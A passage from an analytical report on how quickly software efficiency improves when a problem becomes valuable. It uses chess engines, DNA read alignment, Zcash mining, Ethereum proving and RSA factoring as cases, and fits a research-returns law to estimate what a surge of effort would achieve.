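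That study ended before NNUE arrived. Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested successive versions of Stockfish on one type of processor, so its ratings exclude the effect of faster hardware. Version 12 was the first release with NNUE, and the table compares its gain over version 11 with the trend from version 8 to version 11. The engines also received a little extra time for each move.

| Starting time per player | Earlier gain per year | Gain from version 11 to 12 | Size of discontinuity |
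|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 points | 168 points | 3.7 years |
| 60 seconds | 32 points | 105 points | 2.6 years |
| 144 seconds | 41 points | 90 points | 1.6 years |

In one-minute games the gain was equivalent to about 2.1 times as much computation, which was substantial for a single release but small next to the total slack that Hippke found. The most important change in chess software in decades did not stand out on the Swedish list, which uses much longer games. The top rating there rose by only 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year.

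### A field with little economic urgency

Chess engines have had some commercial buyers, and IBM and DeepMind each put serious resources into the game for a while. But stronger play was never worth enough money to bring about a large, lasting increase in paid research. Volunteers have done most of the recorded work on Stockfish, so we can't learn from chess how fast a well-funded field finds the efficiency gains available to it.

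The record of chess engines shows that a possible hundredfold gain in software efficiency can go unrealized for more than ten years, even when many skilled people care about the problem. More money would probably have shortened that delay, although developers in the 1990s would still have lacked fast computers for testing. Chess programs are also unusually easy to test, because two of them can play thousands of games without supervision and the rules decide who won. In a field where each test takes weeks or needs human judgment, the same number of developers would probably progress more slowly.

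### Draws hide recent progress

Top engines now draw nearly all their games when they start from the normal position and have plenty of time, according to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These draws keep their ratings close together. H. G. Muller gives an example in a forum discussion, *Elo points gain from doubling time*. If one engine wins 9.9 percent of its games against another, loses 0.1 percent and draws the rest, it wins 99 times as often as it loses but leads by only about 34 rating points.

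Draws also partly explain why each doubling of computing time adds fewer Elo points than the last. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that this decline is much smaller when draws are left out of the calculation.

Testers partly avoid the problem by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side has an advantage, and having each engine play both sides. But the rating gap then depends on the openings. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points with unbalanced openings and by 72 with more balanced ones. By the conversion formula, these leads correspond to factors of 3.1 and 1.7.

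A better method is to give the older engine more time until the match is even. In ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17. In one-minute games it was still behind with eight times as long, and the developers estimate by extrapolation that it would need 16 times. (Counting the positions each version examines to reach a fixed search depth gives a factor of 62, which is misleading because newer versions skip more moves on the way.)

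The two versions came out 3.2 years apart, so these factors imply a doubling time of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 years, shorter than the 1.6-year doubling time between versions 3 and 13. The larger factor is so high partly because extra time does little for an engine that already draws most of its games. Still, there is no sign here that the room for efficiency gains has run out. Ratings from long games alone would suggest that it has, because Stockfish gained only 22 points in Computer Chess Index's one-minute games between April 2022 and January 2026.

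## Check cases where the money arrived on a known date

The histories of solvers and chess engines don't show clearly when those problems became urgent. A few other problems became valuable to solve within a year or so, because a new machine reached the market or somebody offered a prize. In these cases we can measure in months how long the efficiency gains took to arrive.

### Short DNA reads

The sequencing machines that spread through genetics laboratories from about 2007 produce huge numbers of genome fragments, called reads, of around 35 letters each. A program then has to find where each read belongs in a known human genome of three billion letters.

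The first programs for this job were too slow for the amount of data. Langmead, Trapnell and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Ultrafast and memory-efficient alignment of short DNA sequences to the human genome* that Maq, one of the fastest free programs, would need more than five months of processor time to align the 140 billion letters in one study. SOAP, another popular program, would need more than three years. The 1,000 Genomes Project was planning to sequence six trillion letters, which would have taken Maq about 18 years of processor time.

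Maq and SOAP looked up short strings of letters in a large table. Langmead and colleagues' program, Bowtie, instead used an index from text searching. Suppose the genome were GATTACA and we wanted to find the read TTA. The index works like a sorted list of every ending of the genome (A, ACA, ATTACA, CA and so on), so all the places where a string occurs are next to each other. The program starts with the last letter of the read, A, which occurs in three places. Adding the letter before it gives TA, which occurs in one place, and adding the next gives TTA. An exact match for a 35-letter read takes about 35 steps, however long the genome is.

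Michael Burrows and David Wheeler published the underlying rearrangement of text in 1994, for data compression, and Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini turned it into a searchable index in 2000. Compression was essential because, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Alignment Algorithms in the Context of RNA-Seq*, older indexes of this kind took 15 to 20 bytes per letter, or at least 45 GB for a human genome. Bowtie's index needed as little as 1.3 GB of memory, so Bowtie could run on an ordinary desktop computer. The original index finds only exact matches, but reads contain errors, so Langmead and colleagues made Bowtie go back and try a different letter when it runs out of matches, preferably where the sequencing was least reliable.

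On the same desktop computer, Maq took almost 18 hours to place 8.8 million reads and Bowtie took 18 minutes, a 60-fold speed-up. On a server, Bowtie was 107 times as fast as Maq. When Langmead and colleagues removed a type of faulty read that slows Maq down, the speed-up fell to 38-fold on the desktop and 60-fold on the server. Bowtie was 351 times as fast as SOAP.

Part of this gain came from accepting a slightly worse answer. Bowtie placed 71.9 percent of the reads, compared with 74.7 percent for Maq, and Bowtie's default mode doesn't guarantee the best match for a read. An option that guarantees the best match is two to three times slower, which would reduce Bowtie's speed advantage over Maq to between 13-fold and 54-fold.

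The index was nine years old when Bowtie appeared in March 2009, but for most of that time hardly anyone had billions of short reads to place. Bowtie came only about two years after the problem became urgent. Two other programs, BWA and SOAP2, adopted the same index in 2009, so the idea evidently did not depend on one team's rare insight. Biologists had also used the index earlier, for example to compare whole genomes.

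Later progress is harder to measure because the task changed. Bowtie 2 and newer versions of BWA handle longer reads and allow for missing or extra letters. *SparkBWA* describes the latest of BWA's three algorithms as faster and more accurate than its predecessor on reads of 70 letters or more, but the paper's own method for gaining more speed is to spread the work over a cluster of computers. Laboratories would have had less reason to use clusters if another fiftyfold software gain had been easy to find.

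### A contest to mine Zcash faster

In many cryptocurrencies, computers called miners compete to solve puzzles, and each success earns new coins. A program that is twice as fast earns roughly twice as much on the same hardware. Solving the puzzles quickly therefore becomes valuable almost as soon as people can sell the coins.

Zcash launched in late October 2016 with a puzzle called Equihash. Miners get a list of about two million random-looking numbers and must find 512 that cancel out when combined bit by bit. In April 2016, the company behind Zcash had written that major optimizations were unlikely because computer scientists had widely studied a very similar problem. It still offered $30,000 in prizes for faster open-source programs. *Zcash Open Source Miner Challenge* (Wilcox-OHearn, 2016) announced the contest to a cryptography mailing list on October 10, though the contest may have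 opened somewhat earlier.

Solar Designer (2016), in *An analysis of Zcash's use of the Equihash proof-of-work scheme*, reviewed the results on November 18. Zcash's own program had needed about 35 seconds per run, and a run finds 1.88 solutions on average, so it produced one solution every 19 seconds. The contestants' programs found "multiple solutions per second" on each processor core. Even two per second would be a 37-fold gain within six weeks of the announcement. (Solar Designer, a pseudonymous security researcher, was a contest judge, and the Zcash company paid for the review.)

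However, Zcash's program was a slow starting point. Equihash's designers had already written a reference program that ran about three times as fast after a small change. Measured against that program, the gain is closer to twelvefold.

The main new idea was a more compact way to record which numbers had been combined. The standard method pairs numbers that agree in their first 20 bits, combines each pair so that those bits become zero, and repeats the process on the next 20 bits. The Equihash paper implied that each combined entry should carry a list of all the original numbers in it, which doubles in length every round. The faster programs recorded only which two entries each new one came from and reconstructed the full list at the end. With Zcash's settings, this reduces the theoretical memory requirement by a factor of up to 57. The programs also grouped similar entries into buckets instead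 of fully sorting them, which is enough to find matches. The first idea appears in a 2002 paper by David Wagner on the related problem, so the gain came partly from applying existing theory, as it did when CPLEX adopted cutting planes in 1998, but here programmers applied it within weeks.

The contest's open-source rule probably helped. In the notes to *Equihash proof-of-work solvers*, one contestant describes borrowing a rival's memory layout and improving it by about 7 percent. The contestant also found that hashing took 45 percent of the running time and asked the rival for a faster hashing routine, which the rival provided. Electric Coin Company lists both programs among the five winners.

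The public results understate how much faster mining became. When the winners were due to be announced, the organizers' side admitted in a forum thread, *Zcash Open Source Miner Winners?*, that faster private programs for graphics processors already existed. The programs' owners could profit from keeping them secret. Some later ideas failed. *Understanding Equihash* (Manning and McDonald, 2017) describes a shortcut that might have doubled the speed, but Equihash rejects the extra solutions it would produce.

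Bitcoin miners have had a far larger financial incentive for much longer, but their puzzle leaves less room for software improvements because it requires computing one fixed hash function repeatedly with different inputs. The best-known algorithmic trick, AsicBoost, shares part of the calculation between several attempts and saves only a modest fraction of the work.

### Proving Ethereum blocks

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network that adds a block of transactions to its records every 12 seconds. The computers that maintain the network normally check a block by rerunning every transaction in it. With a zero-knowledge proof, one computer could run the block and produce a short proof that it did so correctly. The others would then only need to check the proof, which takes very little computation. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the block.

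On July 10, 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set a public target for the Ethereum Foundation. Programs were to prove at least 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds, on equipment that costs no more than $100,000 and draws no more than 10 kilowatts. In December, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) announced that developers had met the speed target. Proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, a factor of 60, and cost by a factor of 45.

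The timing is somewhat unclear. Kadianakis puts the success nine months after the July target, although only five months had passed, and also describes a year-long sprint. Companies were already announcing faster programs every week when Gold set the target, so the target probably focused existing competition rather than starting it.

Multiplying the number of graphics cards by the average proving time per block gives a better measure of software progress than proving time alone, because a company can shorten proving time by adding cards.

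| Program | Graphics cards | Average time per block | Card-seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube (spring 2025) | 200 RTX 4090 | 10.3 s | 2,060 |
| Pico Prism (later in 2025) | 64 RTX 5090 | 6.0 s | 387 |
| OpenVM 2.0 (July 2026) | 16 | 3.9 s | 62 |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview (July 2026) | 16 | 2.4 s | 38 |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview (July 2026) | 4 RTX 5090 | 5.0 s | 20 |

The figures come from the programs' makers, as reported in The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, and Sun (2026), *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*. The card-seconds fell about a hundredfold between the first row and the last, in little more than a year. At the card prices in the MEXC article, the cost of the cards needed to keep up with Ethereum fell from $320,000 to $8,000.

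Some of this gain came from hardware, because the RTX 5090 is faster than the RTX 4090. Comparing Pico Prism with the last row removes that effect and leaves a factor of 19. But large clusters also waste more time on coordination. OpenVM 2.1 uses nearly twice as many card-seconds on 16 cards as on four, so the software gain since Pico Prism is probably smaller, perhaps tenfold. However, the later results are more impressive because Ethereum's limit on computation per block rose from 36 million units in the Pico Prism test to 60 million by July 2026.

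The cleanest comparison is between two versions of OpenVM that Sun tested on the same blocks with 16 cards. The newer version came out three weeks after the older one and was 1.6 times as fast. This doesn't mean that software efficiency was doubling every month, because developers may have worked on the new version for much longer than three weeks, and Sun advises against using the preview in production.

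The ideas came from both mathematics and engineering. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* credits a new proof system for a gain of up to five times over the company's previous program. OpenVM's latest improvement came largely from translating the program to be proved into the C programming language so that existing compilers could optimize it.

The security requirements also changed during the race. Many of the programs relied for their security on unproven mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers disproved in 2025. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. An attacker who forged a proof could create money from nothing. The 45-fold fall in cost may therefore overstate the gain in software efficiency. OpenVM 2.1 keeps 100 bits of proven security, so its speed doesn't depend on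 those conjectures. The Ethereum Foundation also wants tests on the most difficult possible blocks, because an attacker could create them deliberately and average performance is a poor guide to how programs handle them.

### Factoring on ordinary computers

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. A fast factoring program would be very valuable to an attacker, but the best general method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, dates from the early 1990s.

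The number field sieve looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3², when divided by 91. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For large numbers, the computer has to build such a pair of squares from millions of smaller relations. The older quadratic sieve does this too, but the number field sieve works with smaller values, which break into small primes more often.

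*Integer Factorization* (2025) gives the running times of both methods for a number n:

quadratic sieve: exp((ln n)^(1/2) (ln ln n)^(1/2))

number field sieve: exp(1.92 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3))

These formulas leave out correction terms, so they give only rough comparisons. At 100 digits, the two methods need a similar number of steps. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the size websites commonly use, the number field sieve needs about a billionth as many. The gain grows with the size of the number, and nobody has published a comparable one since.

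Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring this 250-digit number took about 2,700 core-years. The record stood for more than six years. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a team at the AI company Cognition used its Devin coding system to factor the 260-digit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. The job took about three weeks from the first prompt and used 13.5 years of graphics-processor time, worth about $400,000. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, then needed ten days and about 30 processor-years.

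Both teams used the number field sieve unchanged. By the sieve's formula, RSA-260 requires about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, or 7,000 core-years on the 2020 hardware, so one year on a graphics processor did the work of about 500 core-years. This gain came from both better hardware and software adapted to it. The processors had been on sale for years, and AI made the tedious programming quick enough for a small team to finish. RSA-2048 is still tens of billions of times harder than RSA-896, far beyond what such engineering can achieve.

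Even an outdated method could still be improved. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports that a hobbyist factored a 140-digit number with the quadratic sieve in about 6,000 core-hours in 2020, and that another programmer has since done it in 1,791. Faster hardware may account for some of this 3.3-fold speedup.

New ideas may still help with smaller keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while 2048-bit keys remain secure. Later in November, rumors spread that an AI company had found a practical factoring method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson denied them, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). A set of Google papers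 was a likely source of the rumors. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes a security executive as saying that the papers prove the number field sieve's running time without the usual assumptions but do not make the sieve faster.

High stakes don't necessarily lead to high spending on research. Most companies that depend on RSA want factoring to stay hard, and the public prize challenge ended in 2007. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to fund better methods and keep them secret. The lack of a better general method in the public record is therefore strong evidence that academic researchers found none in thirty years, but weaker evidence about what researchers would have found if a lot of money had suddenly gone into open research.

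### The same problem on a quantum computer

Quantum computers could factor large numbers with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. No existing machine is close to running it on RSA-2048, but researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of what it would take. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) measures this requirement by multiplying the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by the days of running time. The estimate fell from about 10 billion qubit-days to 70,000 over fifteen years, halving about every eleven months.

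The recent fall in the number of qubits alone is even steeper. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists an earlier estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) cut the number of qubits to below one million, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) to 100,000. Pappalardo and colleagues now estimate 22,593 qubits for 3.14 days.

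Most of the fall since May 2025 comes from better error correction and from assuming a different kind of hardware, rather than from a better factoring algorithm. Physical qubits make errors, so a quantum computer combines many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The 2025 estimate needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic operations. Pappalardo and colleagues need slightly more of both, 1,433 logical qubits and about 7.3 billion gates, but roughly forty times fewer physical qubits. Those physical qubits would have to avoid one type of error for about 100 years, far longer than anyone has measured. If they avoided it for only an hour, the estimate would double to about 45,000 physical qubits.

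The algorithm itself has improved too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) reported circuits with fewer than a billion gates, found by a search driven by a language model. That is at least 6.5 times fewer gates than in the 2025 estimate. The designs trade gates against qubits, so the lowest gate count may require more qubits.

These estimates are weaker evidence than a timed program, because nobody can run the calculation to check for mistakes. But they fit the pattern of the other cases. Detailed planning for large quantum computers is a young field with many unexplored design choices, while people have been improving factoring on ordinary computers for decades.

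### How far the choice of cases biases the result

Software for DNA alignment, Equihash and Ethereum proving each became at least ten times more efficient within two years, and Equihash software did so within weeks. These cases don't show that gains this large follow whenever money arrives, because people write about episodes with large gains and usually publish nothing when a problem becomes valuable but its software hardly improves.

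Grace prefers tests planned in advance. The Zcash contest meets that standard fairly well, since its organizers had even predicted that no major optimization would appear. The Ethereum target also came before most of the results. The DNA case meets the standard less well, since it is well known mainly for the success of Bowtie and BWA. Even a contest announced in advance can be a biased example if we choose it later because of its outcome.

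The successful cases also had immature software. Maq and SOAP were first-generation programs, Zcash's solver was slower than code its designers already had, and real-time Ethereum proving had seemed infeasible a year before companies achieved it. In at least two of the three cases, a useful idea had already been published. Factoring, by contrast, had decades of public work, and its best-known ideas were already in use. The age and quality of existing software may predict the gain better than the amount of new money does.

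Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The owners of the private Zcash miners did not publish their code, and a government that could factor RSA keys efficiently would not announce it. Large gains are probably missing from the public record wherever speed gives one party an advantage over others.

Selection could make the typical gain look much larger than it is. If, for every urgent problem with a 40-fold gain, there were another with no gain, the geometric mean would be only about sixfold. No problem in this example gains sixfold, so a forecaster should give a probability for each outcome instead of an average. Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithm families suggests roughly even odds. A better estimate would require a list of every computing prize and public speed target announced in a given period, drawn up before anyone looks at the results.

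## Estimate the slack and how fast it is used up

A realized gain is only a lower bound on the original slack, which equals the realized gain multiplied by whatever slack remains today. If a program has become 100 times faster since 1990 and somebody makes it another ten times faster next year, our estimate of the slack in 1990 rises from 100 times to 1,000 times.

A pause in progress doesn't show that the remaining slack is small. In 2012, after eight years with hardly any improvement in linear programming, Bixby still saw "considerable room for improvement". Solvers for graphics processors later achieved some of that improvement, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress from these solvers as ongoing.

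The bound can also be too high, if the new program needs memory or processor instructions that computers of the earlier date lacked.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the software gains from the earlier cases. Where possible, it uses direct comparisons rather than chained ones.

| Problem | Measured gain | Early doubling time | Late doubling time | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 3,300× (1988–2004), 9× (2001–2020) | 1.4 years | 6.3 years | Fast climb, then near stall |
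| Integer programming | 12× (1997–2002), 50× (2001–2020) | 1.4 years | 3.5–4.5 years | Steady climb with a tenfold burst in 1998 |
| SAT | At least 50× (1994–1996, selected formulas) | Under 5 months | 3–5 years | Two bursts, then a steady climb |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 32× (2013–2021) | 1.6 years | 0.8–1.2 years | Steady climb with a twofold jump in 2020 |
| DNA read alignment | 13–54× in about 2 years | 4–6 months | Not measured | Single burst |
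| Equihash (Zcash) | 12–37× in 6 weeks | 8–12 days | Not measured | Single burst |
| Ethereum proving | About 10× in under a year | About 3 months | Not measured | Fast climb over many releases |
| Factoring, ordinary computers | No better general method in 30 years | None | None | Flat |

In linear programming, integer programming and SAT, efficiency took at least two and a half times as long to double in the later period as in the earlier one. Chess is the exception, though frequent draws between top engines make its recent figure uncertain. The shortest doubling times come from brief episodes and can't last. If Equihash programs had kept doubling in speed every eight days, they would have become more than ten trillion times faster within a year.

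A burst can also look like steady progress when plotted over a long period. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) plots 21 years of integer programming releases and finds a doubling every 13 months, a trend it calls "surprisingly consistent". That trend includes the tenfold gain of 1998, which accounts for 3.3 of the roughly 19 doublings. Averaging over 1,892 problems of varying difficulty smooths the curve further.

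### A law relating effort to progress

The table leaves out effort, so it can't tell us what a surge of investment would do. Most attempts to answer that question start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency and I is research effort per year. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, so a value of 0.55 means efficiency is growing at a rate of 55 percent a year. If we choose units in which A and I both equal 1 at the start, θ is the starting growth rate.

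The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well people can work in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.3 if λ is 0.4, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Tadepalli (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as a program improves. Progress gets harder because people can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones first. With β at 0.5, a program that has become four times as efficient improves at half its former rate if effort stays the same.

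The returns to research, r, follow from these two exponents. Suppose efficiency doubles. The term A^(−β) then shrinks by a factor of 2^β, and to keep progress at the same rate, I^λ has to grow by 2^β. This requires β/λ doublings of effort. One doubling of effort therefore pays for λ/β doublings of efficiency, so

r = λ/β.

If r is 0.5, developers need four times the effort to double efficiency. If r is 2, twice the effort makes the program four times as efficient. The same is true of cumulative effort if effort grows at a steady percentage rate, because yearly and cumulative effort then take the same time to double.

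The equation sets no minimum on the computation a problem requires, so it implies that enough effort can produce any gain. It therefore estimates how much slack a given amount of effort can use up, but not how much exists. Real problems do have limits. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that r for AI must eventually drop below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits.

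### What a tenfold surge would do

Erdil and colleagues estimate a β of 0.476 and a λ of 0.392 for the chess engine Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by about 55 percent a year. Suppose effort suddenly increases tenfold and stays at that level.

At first, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.392, or about 2.5, which raises the growth rate from 0.55 to 1.36 a year. Further gains become harder as the program improves, and growth falls back to 0.55 a year when A^0.476 also reaches 2.5. Efficiency is then 6.7 times its starting level, which equals 10^r, where r is 0.392/0.476, or about 0.82.

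To find out how long this takes, we can solve the equation for constant effort:

A^β = 1 + β θ I^λ t

Putting in the numbers gives 2.47 = 1 + 0.476 × 0.55 × 2.47 × t, so t is about 2.3 years. Without the surge, A^0.476 would have reached 1.59 in the same time, meaning A would have grown 2.7-fold. So the surge made the program about 2.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

Tenfold effort produces the same sequence of gains 2.5 times as fast. The original team would also have reached a 6.7-fold gain, but after 5.6 years. The lead from the surge keeps growing, to 4.6-fold after ten years, and approaches 6.7-fold in the very long run. These numbers fit Anders Sandberg's doubt that ten times as many people could do ten years' work in one, since with Stockfish's λ they would do two and a half years' work in that time.

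The next table shows how the result changes with r. It keeps λ and the starting growth rate at Stockfish's values and varies β.

| r | Gain when growth is back to its old rate | Years needed | Gain without the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 1.4 | 1.8× |
| 0.82 (Stockfish) | 6.7× | 2.3 | 2.7× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 2.8 | 3.3× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 4.1 | 6.0× |
| 2.4 | 250× | 6.6 | 17× |
| 3.5 | 3,200× | 9.7 | 64× |

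A higher r makes the burst larger mainly by making it last longer. Even at an r of 3.5, progress is only 2.5 times as fast on the first day, because the initial speed-up depends on λ alone. λ therefore matters more than r for predicting what a surge will achieve within a year, but it is much harder to estimate.

### Estimates for five kinds of software

Stockfish has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues took 255 changes in its measured Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 and converted them into efficiency gains. They measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. They then chose the exponents that made the observed history most probable. Their version of the law allowed for random variation and occasional jumps, because the neural network had caused a jump in 2020.

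The best fit gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Changing r by one standard error either way changes the 6.7-fold gain in the worked example to 4.7 or 9.4. The data also provide some evidence that effort matters. If it had no effect, adding it to the model would improve the fit this much by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. When both versions of the model were fitted to the first 80 percent of the data, the version with effort gave the remaining 20 percent about 16 times the probability that the version without it did.

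For four other fields, the team had only an average doubling time for efficiency and a count of people who had published on the subject. A single growth figure can't determine the exponents, so they started with a very broad range of plausible values and used that figure to narrow it (a Bayesian update). Before the update, the 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5.

| Field | Doubling time used | Median r | 90% interval | Simple division |
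|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.46–3.7 | 1.7 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.82–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 | 1.5 |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its figure measures savings in trials rather than in computation. The last column divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. The medians are close to these ratios, so most of the information in them comes from the ratios.

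All four medians are above 1, while Stockfish's estimate is below it. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, the team gives more weight to Stockfish because its data are better. (The threshold of 1 matters mainly when software does the research that improves it.)

### One growth figure can mislead

The SAT estimate is the highest, but the evidence for it is weak. Fichte and colleagues found that solvers had gained at least as much from software as from hardware. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years, and so used a two-year doubling time for software too. But Fichte and colleagues counted solved formulas and did not measure a speed-up. The competition data suggest a doubling time of three to five years. With the same growth in authors, about 8 percent a year, simple division would give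 an r of 1.7 to 2.8 rather than 4.2.

The linear programming estimate has the opposite problem because it comes from two slow decades. Between 1988 and 2004, efficiency rose 3,300-fold. Simple division would give an r of 1.5 for that period too only if research effort had grown more than 200-fold, and nothing in the field's history suggests that it did. More likely, r was much higher while developers were applying old theory and fixing careless engineering, and fell afterward. An estimate of r from one period is therefore unreliable for a period when the stock of easy improvements was very different.

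Simple division can also fail with good data. For Stockfish, dividing 55 percent growth in efficiency by 23 percent growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the condition under which the shortcut is exact, which is that efficiency grows at a constant rate. In the notation used here, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at the rate

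λ × (growth of effort) − β × (growth of efficiency).

For Stockfish this is 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55, or about −0.17. According to the fitted law, Stockfish's progress should have been slowing by about 17 percent a year, toward a growth rate of 0.19. Simple division leaves out this slowdown, which amounts to assuming that a temporarily high rate is permanent.

However, Stockfish's later record does not show the expected slowdown. The recent doubling time of 0.8 to 1.2 years implies a growth rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 per year. Draws probably inflate this rate, and the neural network gave developers new ideas to try. Even so, the lack of a slowdown is a reason to suspect that the true r is somewhat above 0.83.

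### Effort may follow promise

A correlation between effort and progress doesn't prove that the effort caused the progress. When Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, its developers had many promising changes to test. If they ran more tests because improvements had become easier to find, the estimate of λ would be too high. It could also be too low, for example if developers run more tests when improvements are hard to find.

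Economists call this endogeneity. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only through effort. In chess, this might be a donor lending Fishtest a thousand computers for reasons unrelated to the state of the engine. Progress after such loans would show what extra tests achieve. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but found none with enough data. They warn that correcting for endogeneity could overturn their result for chess.

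Steady growth in both effort and efficiency also makes λ and β hard to estimate, because the data can reveal the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. In the team's analysis of US productivity from 1948 to 2014, the two series had a correlation of 0.974. The 66 years of data therefore held only about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations, and the evidence that research effort had any effect was not statistically significant. Stockfish allows a better estimate because its test counts rose and fell. A sudden, datable surge of money would be even better, but nobody seems to have recorded yearly effort in the DNA, Zcash or Ethereum cases.

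### What counts as effort

The way research effort is measured can change the estimate of r by a factor of two or more. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models. The 90 percent interval lay entirely above 1 when they measured effort by published papers, but r was about 0.95 when they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025). OpenAI's inputs had grown very fast, so each doubling of effort appeared to have produced a smaller efficiency gain.

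Both measures leave out relevant research. Papers on language models don't cover ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of building deep networks that came largely from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff excludes academic research the company used. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academia would raise r, since academic effort has probably grown more slowly.

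Counting authors seems an especially doubtful way to measure effort on optimization solvers. It probably includes people who use linear programming to schedule buses, even if their papers contribute nothing to solvers, and it barely counts Edward Rothberg and Zonghao Gu's programming for CPLEX, which produced the largest gain of any release.

Money is also an imperfect measure. When a field suddenly becomes urgent, companies compete for the same few experts and wages rise, so doubling the budget buys less than twice the research. Sometimes there is no sensible way to decide which research to count. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research returns in several industries, wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because the fall depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

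### Hardware improved at the same time

All five estimates come from periods when computers were also improving. For integer programming, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a software gain of 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015 and a hardware gain of about 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. The software figure is chained, so it is probably too high. Epoch AI suggests that the rates are similar because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas.

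If so, some of the efficiency gains credited to researchers came from their computers. Suppose software efficiency grows by 50 percent a year, staff by 10 percent and computing power for experiments by 40 percent. Counting only staff gives an r of 5. If staff and computing each take half the budget, we can weight them equally, so total effort grows by 25 percent and r is 2. In the simplest model of this kind, doubling staff without adding computing power would bring one doubling of efficiency rather than two.

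Chan and colleagues conclude that this confusion biases estimates of r upward for any future where computing power grows slowly or not at all. The size of the bias depends on the field. A developer working on a SAT solver can run a useful test on a few hundred formulas, but one working on a chess engine may need tens of thousands of games to confirm a small improvement.

The law is also less reliable for very large surges. Economists originally used it for inputs and outputs that grew by a few percent a year, and it places no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that, under the law, an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately. A thousandfold surge is a much larger extrapolation from Stockfish's history than a tenfold surge, which is a moderate one.

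### Why the law misses a released backlog

In the law, the rate of progress depends only on current efficiency and current effort. The law has no term for useful ideas that have been published but not yet used. It fits integer programming so badly because much of the tenfold gain of 1998 came from theory that had gone unused for years.

Under the law, if integer programming had Stockfish's exponents and its efficiency was doubling every 3.5 years, effort would have had to rise about 2,400-fold to produce a tenfold gain within one year. But CPLEX's owners needed only a few very good programmers, because other people had already done most of the research.

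Allowing for random jumps, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish, keeps one large gain from distorting the fit but doesn't help predict the next one. In their simulations, jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon and occur at random whether or not a backlog exists.

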